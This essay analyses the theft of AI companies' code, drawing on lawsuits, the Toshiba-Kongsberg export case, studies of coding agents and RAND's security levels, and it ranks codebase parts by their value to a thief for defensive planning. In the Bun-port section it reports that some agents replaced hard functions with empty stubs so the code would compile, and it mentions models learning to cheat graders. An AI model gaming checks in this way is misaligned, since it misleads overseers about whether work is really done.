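Of the rivals, Uber and AllRide had the strongest public evidence against them of using the copied files, and they did worst. Lawsuits partly explain this, because injunctions, dismissals and legal costs can stop a company from benefiting from files that would otherwise have helped it. These cases may therefore understate what an undetected thief could gain. xAI noticed Li's copying after 17 days, but an engineer whose employer never notices will not appear in court records.

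The files are also difficult to separate from the person. Levandowski had worked on Google's cars for years and could have told Uber a great deal without taking any documents. Li knew much of xAI's codebase because he had helped to write it. In Naur's terms, these engineers already had the theory of the programs, or at least of the parts they had worked on. A rival can lawfully get such an engineer's judgement by hiring him. With the files, it would also get exact settings, test cases and many details that he could not remember.

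The cases do not show how much those extra details are worth, because that would require comparing rivals that hired similar engineers with and without their files. If OpenAI's account of Fraiture is true, it hired him without the files, but nobody outside the company has measured what he contributed. In Cao's case, investigators may have learned how much of Autopilot's code he kept and whether anyone else opened it, but the settlement did not make their findings public.

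xAI claimed that the secrets Li took could save a competitor billions of dollars in research and years of engineering. Nothing in the complaint supports this estimate with a comparison of the two companies' methods. OpenAI had been training large models for years before xAI existed, so most of a complete Grok codebase would probably have duplicated programs it already had. It could still have gained from a few better post-training methods, or from evidence that a line of research was a dead end. A start-up with chips and a few experienced engineers would have had more use for the whole codebase. AllRide was in roughly that position, which may be why its ten-week demonstration is the clearest sign in any of these cases that copied code saved time.

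## The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Soviet shipyard machines for cutting ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, a committee through which the United States, its European allies and Japan limited exports to communist countries. After the sale became public in 1987, American officials claimed that it had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. The case is useful evidence because investigators established what the buyer received and where it went, while lawsuits over copied code rarely reveal what the recipient managed to do with it.

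### What the shipyard bought

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian defence study, traces the deal to autumn 1979, when the Soviet import agency Tekmashimport asked a small Japanese trading firm to find a supplier. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys tall, weighed over 100 tonnes and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. The Soviet negotiators insisted on controllers from Kongsberg, which signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad.

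An axis is one direction in which a machine can slide or turn. CoCom normally let companies sell controllers that coordinated two axes at once, but Kongsberg's coordinated nine. Both companies therefore gave their governments false papers. Toshiba Machine declared a two-axis model for civilian electrical work. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, a law firm's inquiry for the parent company also found that records had burned.

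King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a second Toshiba order, from April 1983, for four five-axis milling machines at $10.7 million. The company disguised these as drilling machines.

### How the machines cut a propeller

A propeller blade is twisted, and its angle and thickness change continuously from hub to tip. A foundry casts it slightly too thick, and workers remove the surplus. A machinist with a simple mill can't follow the twist in one movement, so he makes many separate cuts, grinds off the ridges between them by hand and measures the result. Because he can't put metal back, he has to judge where to grind, how hard to press and when to stop.

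Three sliding axes let a machine bring the cutter to any point on the blade, and two turning axes let it tilt the cutter to match the slope there. The controller reads a list of positions and angles and moves all the axes together, then repeats the same path on the next blade. The programmer can control how rough the surface will be through the cutter's radius and the spacing between passes. On a flat surface, a round-ended cutter of radius r, with a distance s between passes, leaves ridges about s²/(8r) high. With a radius of 25 millimetres and passes 4 millimetres apart, the ridges are 0.08 millimetres high. Halving the spacing reduces them to 0.02 millimetres but doubles the cutting time.

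The controller and its software replaced the machinist's skill in steering the cutter and much of his skill in grinding. Someone still had to choose the cutters and speeds, fix the casting in place and check the finished blade. Norway's Export Council gave a related Kongsberg controller a prize in 1979 and praised it for making greater use of the operator's knowledge of machining.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes two kinds of propeller noise, and blade shape affects both. The first is cavitation. Water speeds up as it passes over a blade, which lowers its pressure, and if the pressure falls far enough, bubbles of vapour form and collapse noisily. The pressure drop grows with the square of the speed, so a bump on the blade that deepens the drop by 20% lowers the speed at which cavitation begins by about 9%.

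The second is a regular hum. The hull and fins slow some of the water flowing past them, and each blade gets a small jolt as it passes through this slower water. A seven-bladed propeller turning 100 times a minute gets 700 jolts a minute, which makes a hum of about 12 hertz. Skewed blades, which curve backwards, enter the slow water gradually and soften the jolt. An accurate machine can remove bumps and make the blades alike, but an engineer has to work out the right shape first.

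### Software, visits and spare parts

Kongsberg also supplied programming units that the yard could use to prepare instructions for the machines. Wrubel and King's College London describe the software as covering both the design and production of propellers. No public account explains what the software could do. Wicken describes part of the delivery as a system for mechanical design, so it may have helped engineers draw a blade but not work out which shape would be quiet.

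The sellers provided a lot of help. Toshiba Machine's contract included five years of service and spare parts. Wrubel reports that engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install the four machines, and that Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check them. Kongsberg's staff trained the yard's workers and got the systems running. Soviet customers also took courses in Kongsberg.

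These arrangements suggest that both sides expected the machines to be hard to use without help, but they don't show how hard. In 1987, Norway ended support for equipment that Kongsberg had already delivered, and Japan banned Toshiba Machine from supplying parts or service to communist countries for a year. If the yard still depended on its suppliers, its machines should then have become less reliable. But there are no public figures for the yard's output, and by then its workers had had about three years to learn to use the machines.

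### Whether the machines made submarines quieter

The table sets the deliveries against the years in which, according to Wicken, new classes of Soviet submarine appeared.

| Year | Machines | New submarine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sign contracts | Oscar |
| 1982 | | Kilo |
| 1983 | Two nine-axis machines in place by December | Typhoon |
| 1984 | The other nine-axis machines arrive; the five-axis machines are working by late in the year | Sierra |
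| 1985 | | Akula, Mike, Delta IV |

Norway's defence chief named the Oscar and Typhoon among the quieter new classes. But the first Oscar appeared before the yard had any of these machines, and the first Typhoon almost certainly did too. The machines could have cut propellers for the classes of 1984 and 1985, although the designers must have settled most other features of those submarines years earlier. The yard could also have made new propellers for older boats, so the dates do not rule out a wider effect.

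The Akula is the best evidence for a sudden improvement. The Naval Submarine League quotes the US Navy's intelligence director as saying that the United States had not expected the Soviets to build a submarine that quiet until the early 1990s. It had curved propeller blades and appeared soon after the machines. But it was an entirely new submarine, and American officials also credited the new classes with better engines, hull shapes and coatings.

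Some American politicians claimed that the machines alone had cut submarine noise to a twentieth of its earlier level. They cited a noisy submarine that went into port and came out much quieter, but the shipyard could have changed other parts besides the propeller. A submarine's engines, its pumps and the water moving past its hull also make noise, so a new propeller, even a silent one, could cut the total that much only if the old one had produced at least 95% of it. That might be true of a badly cavitating propeller at high speed, but Wicken infers from Norwegian military statements that machinery was usually the loudest source on nuclear submarines.

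Soviet engineers had also been reducing noise since the second half of the 1960s. Norway's defence research institute estimated that their many small changes halved the noise every three years, which would cut it to a twentieth in 13 years without any breakthrough. Soviet researchers had published important work on quiet propeller shapes between 1969 and 1974.

Other suppliers had already sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg sold the Soviets 32 earlier controllers, some of them for the Baltic shipyard. Most of the controllers ran French five-axis machines that cut ship propellers, turbine blades and propeller models. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports the company's argument that the Soviets therefore already had the technology.

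This argument became stronger when American officials changed their minds about which Toshiba machines cut submarine propellers. According to Wrubel, they came to believe that the five-axis machines did, and that the nine-axis ones served aircraft carriers. If so, the first and more famous sale, of the nine-axis machines, may have done little for submarines, and the five-axis machines started work about a decade after the Soviets began buying French machines. But the French machines may have been smaller or less accurate.

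American officials also blamed John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who spied for the Soviet Union for 17 years. Wrubel writes that Walker's ring warned the Soviets that the United States could track their submarines by propeller noise, which gave them a reason to look for better tools. Both the spying and the sale may therefore have helped make the submarines quieter. Navy Secretary John Lehman held Walker largely responsible for the change, while Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger blamed the machines. Walker's ring had also revealed where American underwater detectors were, which could have helped submarines avoid them without becoming quieter.

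Wicken found that American and Norwegian experts seemed to agree that Soviet workers could already make quiet propellers by hand, but too slowly to produce enough. The Soviet navy had about 300 submarines, and the machines would have let it replace noisy propellers much sooner. This account of the sale's effect fits the evidence best, but the stronger claim has persisted. Bown (2023) describes the deal's purpose as making the propellers "nearly undetectable".

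### Estimates of the damage

American estimates of the damage varied widely. The Pentagon said undoing it would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Wrubel cites a Pentagon official who expected the United States to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years and thought the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. King's College London reports claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

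The dollar figures are estimates of what the United States might spend on countermeasures such as better detection, which could be far more than the machines were worth to the Soviet navy. They are also based on the assumption that the sale alone caused an improvement that had several causes. Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and Kongsberg's sales manager, who faced criminal charges, called the controllers more or less obsolete. Both had reasons to play down the sale, but the Pentagon office that publicised it had a reason to exaggerate, because it was fighting proposals in Congress to relax export controls.

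### Using know-how without understanding it

The yard's workers could cut propellers on these machines without knowing how to build the machines themselves. Toshiba's engineers had worked out how to hold and move a heavy cutter precisely, and Kongsberg's how to coordinate nine movements at once. The yard benefited from this know-how every time it cut a blade, but Soviet engineers would have had to understand it to design a better machine.

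This understanding seems to have been hard to acquire. Soviet customers kept ordering controllers from Kongsberg, and in 1986 the company opened a Moscow sales office that worked on plans for a controller factory in the Soviet Union. Russian Defense Policy's *Cold War Sans CoCom* quotes a 2019 announcement by a Russian plant that it would make a Japanese five-axis machine under licence, and that nobody had made such machines in Russia before. The announcement was an advertisement, though, and the collapse of Soviet industry could also explain the lack of earlier production.

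Kongsberg may have transferred more understanding in another deal, when it sold a repair shop to a Soviet energy company. Norwegian police thought the shop had probably enabled Soviet engineers to upgrade simpler controllers, but couldn't prove it.

A team could likewise use a stolen training framework without understanding it, though Naur's prediction that copied programs are hard to extend would still apply. A team that could already train models might mainly gain speed and scale, as the shipyard probably did.

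But code can give its new owner more than a machine does. A thief can put a copied program on every server he owns, while the yard could not duplicate a 100-tonne mill. He can also read the source code, while the buyer of a machine does not normally get its full design drawings. Source code can serve as two things that a Pentagon panel in the 1970s had separately recommended controlling strictly: detailed design and manufacturing instructions, and key manufacturing equipment.

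In other respects the shipyard was better off than a code thief would be, who gets neither hardware nor help from the supplier. The shipyard's suppliers delivered the machines with their controllers, installed them, trained its workers and promised spare parts. The yard could also check whether a machine had worked by measuring a finished blade against a drawing, but a team training a new kind of model has no comparable specification. A milling machine can stay useful for many years, while training software may fall behind within months.

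## Whether AI coding assistants make stolen code cheaper to use

Unlike the Leningrad shipyard, a code thief has no helpful suppliers, but he can now use AI coding agents. To use an unfamiliar codebase, he would have to find the parts worth having, get them running, replace internal services that he didn't copy, port the code to his own languages and machines, and adapt it to new purposes.

### Finding what matters

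The closest test of the first job comes from Meta (2026), whose engineers tried agents on a private data pipeline of over 4,100 files. The agents often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong. For example, two modes of the pipeline use different field names for the same operation, and swapping them gives wrong output without an error message.

The engineers then had more than 50 specialised agents read every file. For each module, the agents recorded what it configures, how engineers usually change it, what breaks, what depends on it, and what nobody had documented. This produced 59 short guides and more than 50 previously unwritten rules. In early tests on six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40% fewer tool calls. Getting guidance on a complex change took about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and talks with engineers.

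The agents found these rules by reading the files, including the comments, so a thief with the same files could probably have found them too, even though Meta describes the rules as knowledge that had existed only in engineers' heads. Nobody knows how many rules the agents missed, and fewer tool calls don't prove that their edits became more accurate.

A thief also has to find out which parts of the stolen code are better than his own. An agent could compare a stolen training framework with a public one and list every setting that differs. It would have more trouble telling which differences matter, since a setting such as PPO's unusual optimiser constant looks like any other number.

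### Getting it running and replacing missing services

Agents built to install software are good at it. In *HerAgent* (2026), a purpose-built agent set up 110 of 122 code repositories with three attempts at each, while GPT-5 on its own set up 30 with five attempts. The standard was fairly low, since success meant that a testing program could load the repository's tests, whether or not they passed. *DeployBench* (2026) requires the software to run a chosen experiment from a research paper, which is closer to what a thief needs. On CORE-Bench, agents could already do this for papers whose code was known to work.

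Private code often depends on other private programs, such as a job scheduler or a storage system, and agents can write stand-ins for these. The security company StrongDM had agents build working copies of Slack, Jira, Okta and three Google services to test its own software against. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* says that such copies had always been possible but never economical. That is the company's own claim, though the programmer Simon Willison saw a demonstration and was impressed. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that when one model writes both a program and its tests, the two are more likely to share mistakes.

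StrongDM could send requests to the real Slack and see what came back. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent that learned part of the messaging service Telegram the same way, by creating a channel, reading the response and writing a program to interpret it. A thief can't send requests to a scheduler inside someone else's data centre, but the stolen code shows what requests it sends to the scheduler and what responses it is written to handle. That is probably enough to build a stand-in that works on a few chips. The stand-in may still fail on thousands of chips, because the stolen code shows little about how the real scheduler handled heavy use.

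### How Claude ported Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, mostly in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days of May 2026. Memory mistakes had been causing crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

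Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out when the program should free the memory behind each data field. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The work ran as about 50 workflows in Claude Code, each repeating one kind of job in a loop. One copy of Claude wrote or repaired code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

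This code initially had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed one package at a time. They then used Bun's existing tests to find and fix more faults, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

He supervised for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He usually corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work.

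The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line, not counting Sumner's time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for the company that sells the model, so his estimate deserves some caution, but outsiders can check that the port exists. In July Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found 563 Rust file names and the number of an unreleased Bun version.

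By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a result and added a file to a list. Zig ran the whole line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the released version, so the file never reached the list. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Over a million automatic checks had missed both faults. A wrong constant in a training program could be harder to notice, because the run might finish and produce a slightly worse model.

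### What Sumner had that a thief may lack

| What helped Sumner | Whether a thief would have it |
|---|---|
| He had written the original and had ported part of it from another language before | No, unless one of the authors joins him |
| 60,624 tests, in a language that the port didn't affect | Only if he copies the tests and can run them |
| A working original to compare with | Yes, if he has suitable chips and any missing services |
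| A compiler that listed thousands of errors for agents to fix | Yes, for most languages |
| Early access to a leading model | Uncertain |

Access to the model could be an obstacle for a thief. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, and Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model later became unavailable for a time because of US export controls. A thief who sends stolen code to a commercial model also shows it to the model's provider, which may be the company he stole it from. He could avoid this by running an open-weight model on his own machines, probably with somewhat worse results.

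Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. That seems fair for a program with Bun's tests, but training code is harder to test. An agent can check within minutes that a rewritten framework computes the same weight updates as the original on a small model, but checking that a run on thousands of chips stays stable for a month takes a month. Compilers also don't report rounding differences between chips.

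Sumner also kept the design the same so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new code. The agents doing the port didn't have to decide what Bun should do next.

### Trials with familiar and unfamiliar code

The evidence on adapting a program, which means changing what it does, comes from experiments with people. *ChatGPT* (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten advanced students with some industry experience tried to repair the registration feature of an unfamiliar 35,000-line application. The repair involved five files and three outside libraries. Three of the five students with ChatGPT finished within the session, compared with one of the five without it. With so few people, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time. ChatGPT sometimes helped students who were stuck, but sometimes it was the reason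 they were stuck. The sessions took place in early 2025 with GPT-4o, which could answer questions but didn't work through the files on its own as today's agents do.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) gives firmer evidence. Developers with AI assistants finished a programming task in 30.7% less time at the median, and many participants were unfamiliar with the technologies involved. Other developers then changed the code by hand, and whether it had been written with AI made no significant difference to how long they took. After this one round of changes, there was no clear sign of the clumsy patches that Naur feared, though the damage he described took years to build up.

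The best-known trial tested developers on code they already knew, whereas people using stolen code would usually be new to it. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

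That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and over 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

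METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time.

The developers in METR's study already knew their projects, so they had little to learn from an agent's explanations. A thief's engineers would know almost nothing about the code at first and should gain more. The trials on unfamiliar code weakly support this, but nobody has compared developers who know a codebase with developers who don't, using current agents on the same code.

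### Agents that could do everything except the research

A thief who wants to overtake his victim has to do new research with the stolen tools. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked authors of those papers to grade the results. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's new data differs from its usual data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for graphics chips.

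The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to fix one bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, ended similarly.

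The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. Agents do well at work with a clear score, so they could help a thief tune a stolen framework to run faster on a new cluster. They would probably be less help in deciding what to try after a promising method fails, which is closer to the work they did badly.

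### Can a model rebuild a program's theory?

Naur thought nobody could recover a program's "theory", its programmers' understanding of how it works and why it was built that way, from documents alone. It is unclear whether an AI coding agent could recover it from the code, its history and its tests.

The best argument that AI coding assistants make stolen code easier to use is that an agent can test a program as well as read it. In Naur's compiler example, Group B misunderstood the design and found out only when its designers objected. An agent that misunderstands a program can find out by running a small experiment and seeing its prediction fail. Monperrus argues that code is the first medium of knowledge that can check its own contents in this way. In his analysis of 29,260 recorded agent sessions, about one line of code in four served only to run such checks. There are also signs that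 models keep track of a program as a whole. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that properties of the current program, and even of versions the agent had not yet written, could be read from a model's internal state. An agent can also record whatever it learns for the next agent to use, as Meta's agents did. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues, against Naur, that good prose can convey a program's theory.

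The strongest argument that AI coding assistants don't make stolen code cheaper to use is that the files leave out much of the reasoning behind it. Running a program shows what it does, but not which alternatives its developers rejected or why. The reason may be a failed experiment that nobody recorded, or a cluster that the company has since replaced. A model can suggest a plausible reason, but a thief can't ask the developers whether it is right. Kirgis and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt the optimistic view of these assistants. Their agents misjudged what their own results meant, even though they had written the code and had complete logs.

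The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge". Monperrus uses it for claims that can be stored in a file without anybody knowing them, while Naur meant an ability. A thief needs the ability, but either a person or a model can have it. On current evidence, agents can explain what most parts of a program do, and can make routine changes when tests quickly expose mistakes. Naur's "strictly impossible" now looks too strong for that kind of work, but still about right for recovering the reasons behind a training recipe, unless somebody wrote them down.

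### Cheap software also makes theft less useful

The same agents also help people build software without stealing code. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code write a working coding agent from a 926-word description, and that agent then wrote another from the same description. After the Claude Code leak, one developer rebuilt its core within hours. A competent team has little reason to steal a program if it can get its own version for a few thousand dollars.

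Stealing code saves the cost of developing it independently, minus the cost of making the stolen copy useful. In a hypothetical case where a program costs $10 million to develop and $4 million to understand and adapt, stealing it saves $6 million. AI coding agents lower both the cost of development and the cost of adapting a stolen copy.

| | Build it | Use a stolen copy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
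| Without agents | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Agents cut both costs by 80% | $2 million | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Agents cut only the cost of use | $10 million | $0.8 million | $9.2 million |

The middle row applies to software whose main cost is programmers' time. Stealing it saves much less than before, although a group with only $1 million can now afford to use the copy. The last row applies to anything whose main cost was computing time or years of operation, because having agents read the results costs far less than repeating the work. Most parts of a training codebase contain some of both.

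| Part | Where stealing saves less | Where stolen copies become more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Programs that extract, filter and deduplicate text | Settings and mixtures from large ablations |
| Training framework and cluster software | Ordinary functions, which public software also covers | Rules for handling faults on very large clusters |
| Kernels | Common operations, for which AI already writes correct kernels | Fast kernels for secret model designs, which give an agent exact outputs to match on another chip |
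| Reinforcement learning environments | Copies of applications and simple tasks | Graders with repairs for tricks that models have found |
| Agent and evaluation harnesses | Most of the program | Lists of faulty tests and tested settings |

The table is a judgement, since nobody has measured either effect on a real training codebase. It also depends on how well agents do research. If they learn to choose experiments better than the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, a rival could rediscover a good setting with fewer runs, so stealing that setting would save it fewer runs. Each large run would still need the same chips for the same number of days.

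## Which code is worth most to a thief, and what developers should protect

Stolen code loses value while a thief learns to use it. In that time, the thief's own researchers might have found some of the same improvements, and the company that was robbed keeps making new ones. Code that helps within days may therefore be worth more than better code that takes a year to adapt.

### What a delay costs

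The estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for 2012 to 2023, in which the required compute halved about every eight months, gives a rough way to price a delay. Suppose a company is L months ahead of a thief, the thief takes everything that makes up the lead, and he needs d months to get it working. If the required compute halves every h months, the theft helps him as much as multiplying his compute by

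2^((L − d)/h)

The formula subtracts the delay because the thief could have made d months of progress without stealing anything. Dean (2025) put the American lead over China at around six months in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. With that lead and an eight-month halving time, a thief who could use everything at once would gain a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7. Three months of porting would reduce that factor to about 1.3, and six months would eliminate the gain.

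Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed a slightly faster rate in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, with efficiency improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the required compute halves every 7.2 months. The last row of the table is hypothetical and assumes that progress has doubled in speed since 2023.

| Time for the required compute to halve | Six-month lead, used at once | After three months of porting |
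|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| 7.2 months | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 4 months (hypothetical) | 2.83 | 1.68 |

Faster progress makes the theft more valuable, but it also means the thief loses more by waiting. Three months of porting removes 23% of the multiplier at the eight-month rate and 41% at the four-month rate.

These are modest gains for a well-funded thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer gets 1.7 times the compute in about four months just by continuing to buy chips.

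Aschenbrenner thought that secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute, mainly because he expected American companies to be years ahead. At his rate of efficiency gains, a factor of 10 corresponds to a two-year lead and a factor of 100 to a four-year lead. Porting time also matters less when the lead is long. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a two-year lead is worth a factor of 8, and three months of porting reduces that only to about 6.

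The formula probably overstates what a codebase alone would give, since part of any lead is knowledge in people's heads. It also assumes that the thief would have kept pace with the company without stealing. A group falling further behind would lose less by waiting.

### Ranking the parts for three kinds of thief

The two tables below are a judgement based on the experiments and cases in the earlier sections. No source ranks the parts of a training codebase by their value to a thief, and nobody has tested the tables against a real theft.

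| Part | Time saved | Portability | Other resources needed | Shelf life | Public substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs | Months, if they cover large runs | Good across chips, weaker across model sizes | Compute and people who can interpret them | Long for general lessons, short for settings | Few |
| Environments and graders | Months for private ones | Good | A capable model and computing time | Short, but longer for a thief with a weaker model | Many, free or for sale |
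| Data pipelines | Months at most for English web text | Good, though settings depend on scale | Raw text and computing time | Fairly long | Good for web text |
| Training frameworks | Months on very large clusters, little on small ones | Moderate | A large cluster | Until the hardware changes | Good for basic methods |
| Kernels | Weeks or months | Poor | The same chips | About one chip generation | Good for common operations |
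| Evaluation harnesses | Weeks | Good | Little | Short, as models master the tests | Good |

The order of value depends on who has the files. The rival laboratory in the next table has a large cluster of the same chips and a complete codebase of its own. The state has money, engineers and many chips of another make. The small group has a few hundred ordinary chips and would start from an open-weight model.

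| Rank | Rival laboratory | State with different chips | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiment logs | Experiment logs | Environments and graders |
| 2 | Environments and graders | Environments and graders | Experiment logs |
| 3 | Data pipelines | Data pipelines | Evaluation harnesses |
| 4 | Kernels | Training frameworks | Data pipelines |
| 5 | Training frameworks | Evaluation harnesses | Kernels |
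| 6 | Evaluation harnesses | Kernels | Training frameworks |

A rival laboratory already has a working version of every program, so it gains most from results that took a lot of compute to produce. If a log shows that a data mixture failed on a very large model, the rival can cancel its own test the same day. It could legally buy many training environments, but not the ones the victim built and then repaired after its models learned to cheat. Kernels rank fourth because the rival has the same chips and could immediately run a fast kernel written for an unpublished model design.

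Kernels rank last for the state. DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main libraries about 20 months after R1, and even a fraction of that delay would use up a six-month lead. Logs, environments and data settings depend much less on the chips than kernels do. Training frameworks rank higher for the state than for the rival because rules for finding faulty machines could help a state that is building its first very large cluster. Linwei Ding appealed to this need in his application to a Shanghai talent programme, writing that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

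A small group can't afford to pretrain a large model, so most of a frontier training framework is useless to it. It could use stolen environments to improve an open model. Logs would also help if they covered post-training at a size the group could afford.

I am more confident about the top and bottom of each column than about the middle. Some parts are also hard to use without others. For example, a log that refers to a setting by its name in the code is hard to read without the code, so the separate rankings understate what a thief would gain from having both. Logs will probably drop in the ranking if AI agents become good at choosing experiments.

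### RAND's six properties and five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights by six properties. Four affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want it.

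A threshold in a data filter, for example, is only a few characters long. Many engineers can see it in a configuration file, but a user of the finished model can't. It works on any chip, though a developer with a very different training budget may need another value. A simulated copy of an office program is much larger and harder to steal unnoticed, and it stays useful longer than the tasks built on it.

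The framework sets out five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes that the protections an earlier RAND study recommended for model weights are in place.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Scale of the attack | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
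| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Access by job role, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, strict travel rules |
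| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, vetted staff, no remote work on protected insights |

The third level also covers insiders, although an insider usually has much less money than a criminal group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a weaker claim for the fifth level than for the others. They write only that someone could plausibly claim such a system would stop most top-priority state operations.

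They think most developers could adopt the first two levels quickly, and many probably have. The third is common in defence contracting. The fourth and fifth may require years of preparation and government help. The framework doesn't specify which level a company should choose. It also doesn't match protections to kinds of insight, because one insight often exists in several forms.

The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study worried most about people, including employees who reveal something in casual conversation. Better control over the repository would not prevent such disclosures.

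### How compartments work and what they cost

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work into parts and giving each person access only to the parts they need. It is the main principle of the RAND framework, which illustrates it with an invented company. One team there has found a recipe that trains models with much less compute. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different data.

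Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen asks through her manager and gets a summary of the part that concerns her. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe prepares the summary, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and a hidden mark in the summary identifies it as Chen's copy. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a security officer reviews the summary before it reaches her on a physical storage device.

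An intruder who took over Chen's account would get the entire recipe in the first case and only a summary in the later ones. Having only part of a system would also slow the thief down. Agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments failed more often when more of a program was missing. By the earlier formula, each extra month of delay cuts the value of a stolen copy by about 8%.

Compartments also hide things from the company's own researchers. The person who writes Chen's summary has to guess what she needs, and may guess wrong, as Collins's laser builders often did. If Chen could read the full recipe, she might notice that it fails on a type of data its developers never thought about. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is especially hard for AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas.

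The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether strong security was worth the expense. Most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they differed on how much the protected insights were worth.

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would be better off doing research at 90% speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. He added that a single company might still refuse to slow down, because it would fall behind rivals that didn't.

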